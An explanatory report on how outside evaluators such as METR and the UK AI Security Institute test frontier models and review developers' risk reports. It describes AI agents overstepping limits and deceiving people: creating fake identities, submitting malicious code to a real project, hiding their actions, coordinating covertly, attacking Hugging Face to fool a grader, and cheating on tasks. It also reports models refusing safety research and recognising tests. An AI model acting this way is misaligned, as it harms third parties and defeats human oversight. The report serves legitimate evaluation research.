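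METR first works out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the task as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, METR counts it as a four-hour task. For some tasks it has no reliable times, so it uses expert estimates instead. METR thinks its times are probably too long for someone who already knows the project, because the professionals it hires start without that knowledge.

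METR then uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness and runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring. METR also checks that the agent had a large enough token budget. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

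P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b is the slope, which describes how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and that chance is 50%.

Suppose that a model has a horizon of 16 hours and, for illustration, a slope of 0.6. A 64-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the model's chance is 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23%. The curve also gives the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Setting P to 0.8 gives

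log₂ t = log₂ 16 − (ln 4) / 0.6 ≈ 1.69

so t is about 3.2 hours. Anyone who needs a fairly reliable agent should therefore plan around a much shorter task than the headline number suggests.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Human time is an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model, so a model doesn't have an even chance on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

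Unlike most jobs, the tasks also have clear goals and automatic grading. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

METR mainly adds a common scale to what a system card provides. Its page covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and several Chinese developers, some released years apart. METR's original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years, a trend that nobody could have worked out from the companies' own documents.

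### Running out of hard tasks

The newest estimate on METR's page, from May 8, 2026, is for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR put the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans about 2.7 doublings, or more than a year and a half of progress at the original rate. METR added a notice with this estimate that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

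METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires tasks that the model often fails. When a model passes almost everything, the estimate depends on the few longest tasks. If there were only five of these, one broken task would change the pass rate at that length by 20 percentage points. More long tasks would help, but timing a single attempt at a 40-hour task takes a skilled person a full working week.

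The method seems fairly stable where METR has enough tasks. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks that January, it recalculated the horizons of 14 models, and the new values were generally within the old confidence intervals.

Anthropic's own results for Mythos Preview are compatible with METR's. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about the model, cites Anthropic's report that the model completed two out of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour time horizon would pass at least two of three 40-hour tasks about 23% of the time, and a model with a 55-hour horizon would do so about 60% of the time. Anthropic's result favours the upper part of METR's range, but three tasks are weak evidence. The comparison also assumes one attempt per task and tasks similar to METR's.

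The essay's extrapolation gave a horizon of 87 hours, above METR's whole interval. METR can't rule out a horizon that long with much confidence because its tasks are too short.

METR has not published time horizons for several later models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, partly because it has limited capacity. It still tests new models in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, has a section on METR's capability report. Researchers are also looking for cheaper ways to measure very capable models, such as training AI judges to estimate how long a task would take a person. Some of these methods would not measure ability in human hours, which would make new models harder to compare with old ones.

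### Cyber and biological abilities

AISI tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are realistic simulated networks. An agent must complete many steps without help to reach a goal, such as accessing protected data. This is closer to a real attack than a single hacking puzzle, because one failed step can stop everything that follows.

In spring 2026 AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show how often the model would complete Cooling Tower, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

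Anthropic had made dramatic claims about Mythos Preview and, when it announced the model, launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. AISI agreed that the model was a step up from earlier ones, but added that cyber performance was advancing rapidly in general. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' main point, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results therefore support Anthropic's claim that the model is very capable at hacking, but give less support to the idea that it was far ahead of other companies' models.

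UK AISI tests what models know about chemistry and biology and how useful they are as agents in those fields. According to the industry group techUK, its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models' knowledge had gone well beyond PhD level. Agents with search or the ability to run code were also becoming more useful for parts of biological design. These findings combine results from more than 30 systems, so they help track the field but are of little use for checking one company's system card.

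SecureBio's virology test covers practical laboratory problems whose answers are hard to look up. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, half of what OpenAI's o3 scored in 2025. SecureBio's and OpenAI's results differed on whether o3 was better than o1, because OpenAI had used an easier version of the test.

A high score on such a test is weak evidence that a beginner could use the model to make something dangerous. Someone with excellent written advice may lack the equipment or practice to carry out a difficult experiment. To measure how much the model helps in practice, evaluators would have to watch people work in a laboratory with and without it, which is slow and expensive.

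### The strength of safeguards

A model's abilities matter less to the public if its safeguards reliably stop it from using them for harm. AISI's specialists test the safeguards by trying to get past them and recording how long it takes. They look especially for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many harmful requests.

The time that red-teamers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's summary of the *Trends Report*. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable in some way, and the level of protection varied between companies.

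This is real progress, but several hours of expert work is not much of an obstacle for a well-funded group. AISI's staff are unusually good at finding jailbreaks, so a typical user would need longer or would never succeed. But a person who finds a universal jailbreak can share it, and the next user then needs almost no time.

Developers often test safeguards by sending a fixed set of harmful requests and counting how many the system blocks. A company could accurately report blocking 99% of them even though AISI finds a method that defeats the same system, because the company tested familiar requests while AISI looked for the worst case. The worst case matters more when deciding whether to rely on a safeguard against terrorists.

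It is hard to tell how often AISI and developers agree about individual models. The government summary gives a trend without naming the models. The joint test of GPT-5.5 produced only one result, so there is no second result to compare it with.

### Tests of how models behave

Apollo Research tests models in situations where they could gain something by deceiving people. In its test, GPT-5.5 did not underperform on purpose. OpenAI published this result and disclosed that the model had often suspected it was being tested, so OpenAI and Apollo did not disagree in public. But readers have only OpenAI's account of the result.

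AISI has tested whether models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research, sometimes because it involved their own training. Open refusal is much less worrying than sabotage, but it still matters to a developer that relies on its models for safety work.

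### The July 2026 incident

AISI's most striking evidence about how models behave came from a test meant to measure their hacking ability. In July 2026, it was testing seven models on two cyber ranges. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On July 28, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

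UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that the staff then found Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model had researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files, some of them harmful.

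The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. In total, it identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

AISI ran Mythos 5 on the challenge 43 times, and about one run in five went wrong. That rate is hard to interpret because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind.

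AISI accepts part of the blame because it had never told the agents to avoid real people and nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task appear impossible within the agent's limits, but the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was more critical of the set-up, writing that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off.

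AISI had opened the internet connection itself, so the models did not escape from a closed test environment. It has since tightened control over internet access and is introducing live monitoring. The test also ran with the filters off, unlike in ordinary use. Even so, AISI said it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

### AISI's replay

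At first AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos 5 knew that its target was real. The model had called the people it was attacking "personas", which suggested that it thought they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI investigated this by replaying the incident without internet access.

They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either asked the model directly about the maintainer or let it continue while another system invented realistic responses to its actions.

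After about four such additions, Mythos 5 described an attack as harmful and out of bounds more often than not, but it kept attacking when it resumed work. With 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

A lack of information alone therefore can't explain the model's mistake. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, and the model took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent. Many human programmers use Claude, so the file was no evidence either way. Whenever the researchers found a clearly invalid argument, it supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

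Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it arises because training rewards models too strongly for completing tasks. They admit that the evidence for this cause is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. Motivated reasoning is a problem for developers who use a second AI system to read a model's reasoning and flag bad behaviour. If the reasoning contains a plausible excuse, the second system may fail to flag the behaviour.

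Six of the seven models in this part of the study often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

The researchers then created 100 new scenarios to find out how common the behaviour was. Each contained a hacking challenge with a permitted target and a record of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it didn't.

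| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
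| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but when GPT-5.5 didn't attack, it was mostly because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with the same attitude might attack. This could partly explain why the rate was higher for GPT-5.6 Sol and higher still for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 4.8 often ran out of space for its work, so its rate might have been higher in a longer test.

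The table includes Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released in September without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026) writes in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5, at least on this test.

### Anthropic's account of the same event

On October 23, the day AISI announced its findings, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs, which matches AISI's count. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic could not easily have played the incident down, because AISI had already described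 it publicly in August.

Both organisations also found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic may have trained the newer models better, or those models may have been better at noticing when they were being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues say their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

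The two analyses were not fully independent. AISI and Anthropic discussed their findings as they worked, and a few researchers from each could read the full transcripts. AISI was investigating a failure of its own test, so it too had an interest in the outcome. It has arranged to share the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

Anthropic had already investigated four similar incidents, in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during tests built by a different evaluator. That evaluator had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for such cases.

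Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While collecting transcripts to give to METR, the company found a fourth incident in a group that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. No outside evaluator could have searched that many of Anthropic's transcripts without its help, but Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident when it did if METR hadn't been waiting for the transcripts.

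### When models recognize a test

Evaluation awareness can distort these tests in opposite ways. A model that believes its target is fake may attack even though it would leave a real person alone, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. A model that believes someone is testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, may behave unusually well.

AISI's replay had both problems. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may not reflect what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the first experiment for this reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Newer Claude models were much more suspicious while they worked, and they attacked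 least.

According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests by the end of the year.

A simple calculation shows how much information this can destroy. If a model never misbehaves in n runs, the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is

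1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 runs, this limit is about 3%. Suppose the model suspected a test in 96 of them, so only the other four show how it behaves when it doesn't. For four runs, the limit is about 53%, so a perfect score would be compatible with a model that misbehaves half the time when it doesn't suspect a test.

That count is pessimistic, because a model can mention that it might be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway, in which case all 100 runs are informative. The size of the problem depends on how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, which AISI's 96% doesn't measure.

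Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is much lower, at 43%. It comes from a different kind of test, in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state looks for signs that the model is aware of being tested. The comparable figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic counts only cases in which this awareness seems to have shaped a real choice. AISI counted every case in which the model considered that it might be in a test, so the two results don't contradict each other, and both suggest that the problem is serious.

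Anthropic's measure is closer to what a reader needs, but as cheema points out, the system card offers little or no estimate of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. To find out, evaluators could run more and less realistic versions of the same scenario and compare the results. They could also remove the clues that models mention in their reasoning. AISI says it is working on more realistic simulations, though a model that is good at spotting tests may find clues the evaluators overlooked.

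Even evaluators who can read a model's reasoning may see fewer signs in future that it suspects a test. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. If models write down less of what influences them, counts based on written reasoning will increasingly understate how often they recognize a test.

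Bad behaviour is therefore more informative than good behaviour in these tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. In July, Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated, and some models have made similar claims during ordinary use.

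## Reviews of developers' own risk reports

Developers usually argue that a model is safe by combining test results with claims about how they trained the model, how closely they monitor it and what it would have to do to cause a catastrophe. An outside evaluator can check this argument by reading the developer's risk report and the evidence behind it, without running new tests. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports this way since 2025.

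### How a review works

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and similar models would, on their own, take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

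METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a process that took about ten weeks. Anthropic gave a small METR team the full report, a version with its planned redactions, a draft of the internal review, and some raw data from earlier tests. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its review depended on. For example, it asked Anthropic to confirm that it had not trained the model to hide dangerous abilities and that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose during training. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. It completed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies.

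The reviewers then restated Anthropic's case as a list of claims. For each claim, they judged whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether its reasoning was sound and whether they agreed. They graded their objections as minor, significant or critical, where a critical objection is one likely to change the report's main conclusion.

METR also judged the redactions, which mostly concerned how Anthropic trains its models. It considered whether Anthropic had good reasons for them, whether the public interest in the information outweighed those reasons, and whether any redacted passage affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions reasonable, but persuaded Anthropic to say more publicly about the evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than earlier models. That evidence included an estimate of the computing power used in training, which METR could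 not verify.

Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before METR published it, and made no changes. For three later reviews, Anthropic could also veto publication. METR has said it wants to limit the company's control to redactions.

### The 2025 pilot

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. It mainly objected to the claim that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR argued that even if this was true, a model might not need complex reasoning to recognize a test or hide a bad goal, because it could learn in training to do both without writing anything down. Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour would then be less reassuring than the company claimed.

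The checklist produced the pilot's most useful result. If a developer penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later described, in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, how it had dealt with the problem.

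METR couldn't have learned this from the report because the people who wrote it didn't know. METR's question was valuable because it led Anthropic to check.

Anthropic fixed many other problems before publication. An earlier draft of METR's review had 23 objections, six of them significant, and the final version had 12, three of them significant. Some of the 12 were new, so METR dropped more than half of its original objections. Someone who reads only the published review would therefore have little idea how much the process improved the report.

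### Claude Opus 4.6

For the next report, METR solved this problem by publishing two reviews, one of the version Anthropic sent in February 2026 and one of the revised version from March. METR recommends the first review because it covers the report as Anthropic originally wrote it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. The table shows its ratings of the four general claims in Anthropic's February version.

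| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous misaligned goals | Significant issues | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
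| The model's limits make ambitious harmful actions very difficult under existing safeguards | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

The second and third claims show why METR rated each claim separately. METR accepted that the tests had found no dangerous goals, but doubted that the tests would have caught a model hiding such goals. Many of the tests used artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how often Opus 4.6 recognized the scenarios as artificial or how this affected its behaviour.

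METR's own tests added to this doubt. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. METR had used different software and detection methods for the two models, so the increase is uncertain. But Anthropic's assessment had missed some low-severity misbehaviour of this kind, and METR reasoned that the assessment might also have missed more serious cases.

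METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do. The company relied mainly on a small staff survey, which METR examined more closely in its next review.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and some answers revealed problems that readers of the report couldn't see. One concerned a test of whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological flaws and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. The model's weaker ability was reassuring, but the flaws made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

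After Anthropic's March revision, METR removed two significant objections, six minor ones and another that private answers had already resolved. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had not said clearly enough what abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. The objections about evaluation awareness remained. METR also recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring from 10% of Claude Code to nearly all of it.

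### The staff survey

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covered several dangers, including AI that could automate research and so speed up the development of dangerous technology. Anthropic argued that the risk of this causing a catastrophe was very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied primarily on a survey.

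Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's case.

One significant objection was to the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%. Even a unanimous result therefore could not show that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

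METR also doubted that employees could judge this well, especially if they had spent little time with the model. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. Poor calibration makes the answers from Anthropic's staff weak evidence in either direction, but it doesn't necessarily mean that they underestimated Opus 4.6, since the programmers in the trial overestimated how useful AI was.

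The survey's wording may have encouraged answers that implied low risk. In the introduction, Anthropic told employees that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in the company's safety policy that requires stricter protections. The heading above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the wording and the small number of responses minor problems.

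The employees also agreed less at first than Anthropic's summary suggested. Three originally said the model would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and two said it already could. If the 16 were typical of Anthropic's researchers, plausibly between 14% and 56% of those researchers would have given one of these answers.

Anthropic contacted those five employees and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR found no sign of strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. The follow-up was also one-sided, because an employee who had mistakenly given a low-risk answer would not have had the same chance to correct it.

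One of the five never directly answered the original question, even after the follow-up. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 of the 16 employees put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

Two other objections would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had used AI research as an early indicator for other fields without showing that models would automate AI research before they automated dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity. It had also concentrated on full automation, although progress could speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

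METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

The review's ratings are easy to misread as a judgment of Anthropic's argument alone, because they also reflect outside evidence. METR raised no critical objections, but wrote that without this evidence it would have requested much more information, and would have rated some objections as critical if the answers hadn't been good enough.

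METR again published an original review and an updated one. The updated version leaves out the objection about the missing answer, because METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey. It keeps the objections to the survey itself, which rewording the report couldn't fix.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next report covered its models up to July 15, 2026, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. METR reviewed two sections. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic had raised its estimate of this misalignment risk from very low to low. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed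 that the risk was low. METR made small changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept its conclusions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, drew on much more information. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data, which METR also used for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

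Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy has two parts. The company must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI is causing the increase, rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power. A company could meet both conditions while people still directed the research, so the threshold covers the partial automation that METR said the February argument had missed.

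In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The company's central estimate was a speedup of just under twofold. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true speedup was more than twofold.

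METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied research was running 1.97 times as fast as before. METR thought "about double" would have been a more informative description than "below double". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates, so the figure can't show whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold.

METR and Anthropic therefore seem to have disagreed less about the evidence than about how to describe it. Both thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold, but the public report made this sound less likely than the private one did, which only someone who had read both could have noticed.

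They agreed that the risk was low, but the threshold could still have been crossed, because it is meant as an early warning, which is only useful if it comes before the danger is high. By November, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

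### Reviews at other developers

OpenAI has allowed similar but narrower checks. It answered an assurance checklist for GPT-5, and according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. The outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments covered the methods and results of one study of misuse, whereas Anthropic's reports combine many kinds of evidence into an overall judgement of risk.

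Google and Meta took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but the report was METR's own assessment and not a review of the companies' arguments.

### What a reviewer can't see

A document review is good at finding conclusions that go further than the evidence. For example, METR needed no new experiment to see that an answer of "below 50%" can't establish a very low risk. A document review is much worse at finding facts the developer left out, and worse still at finding facts the developer doesn't know.

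Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report without having noticed a gap in its biological safeguards, which it disclosed only in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. METR did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, but even a careful reading would probably not have revealed that the filters were off. A checklist question might have prompted Anthropic to look, as one did in 2025, but only if METR had thought to ask it.

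Unreleased models make this problem harder. METR could partly make up for the weak evidence about Opus 4.6 by testing the model and looking at what happened when the public used it. Model 2 had no record of public use, so a reviewer had to depend much more on what Anthropic chose to share. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, which should let evaluators check more of these facts themselves.

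## Evaluators working inside AI companies

AI developers have their newest models write code, run experiments and help train other models, often long before release. An evaluator who tests one of these models through an outside interface can learn what it can do, but not which company systems it can change or whether anyone would notice if it misused them.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Outsiders who tested only OpenAI's products could not have examined it. Even with access to the prototype, they would probably have missed the problem, because the agents coordinated through part of OpenAI's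 infrastructure.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that if a developer built a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test remotely, evaluators would struggle to verify that the copy was accurate, and the developer would have to update it whenever its models, tools or permissions changed. Remote access to sensitive systems also usually means sending login credentials over the internet, where somebody could steal them. Evaluators on site can instead use the company's own computers in a secure room.

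Evaluators in an embedded assessment can question the engineers who run a safety system, read internal messages and ask for more data when something looks odd. They can also compare what the company tells them with what they see. Banks and nuclear plants have long had on-site inspectors with legal powers, whereas AI evaluators have mostly depended on the company's consent.

### The first pilots

METR's Frontier Risk Report covers February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving.

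METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents had the means, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to stop. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

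METR assessed whole companies instead of single releases, so it could include models the public had never seen. However, it tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, so its report is little help in judging which had the weakest safeguards.

The companies could not block the report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But until a company had approved the use of its information, it could leave the pilot without any announcement. Readers therefore can't tell from the report whether a fifth company joined, received bad results and withdrew. METR also mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither well supported nor very relevant.

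Around the same time, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing some of its systems for monitoring AI agents. METR reports that the researcher found several previously unknown weaknesses. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise, which was the first embedded assessment at a leading AI developer. Finding several problems in three weeks suggests that more remained, though one person testing part of the monitoring can't show how secure the rest is.

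### The investigation at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study what its agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI in late July, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages.

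About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used the store as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they expected an automated grader to read the records of their work and reject any flag obtained without solving the task, so they organised large projects to deceive it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were worried about, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

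A single agent assigned much of this work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received tasks from it, either directly or through other agents. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, but even 17% is surprising for agents that were not supposed to be in contact.

The researchers' main evidence was the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. The agents had tampered with some of this evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, an agent had at some point successfully disguised which command it was running. All the examples they found were minor, but agents can also tamper with such records when a company relies on them for monitoring.

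The investigation had other serious limits. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the researchers could not query the model, so they couldn't test their explanations by changing the situation and seeing whether the model behaved differently. They also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They ran the agents on about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

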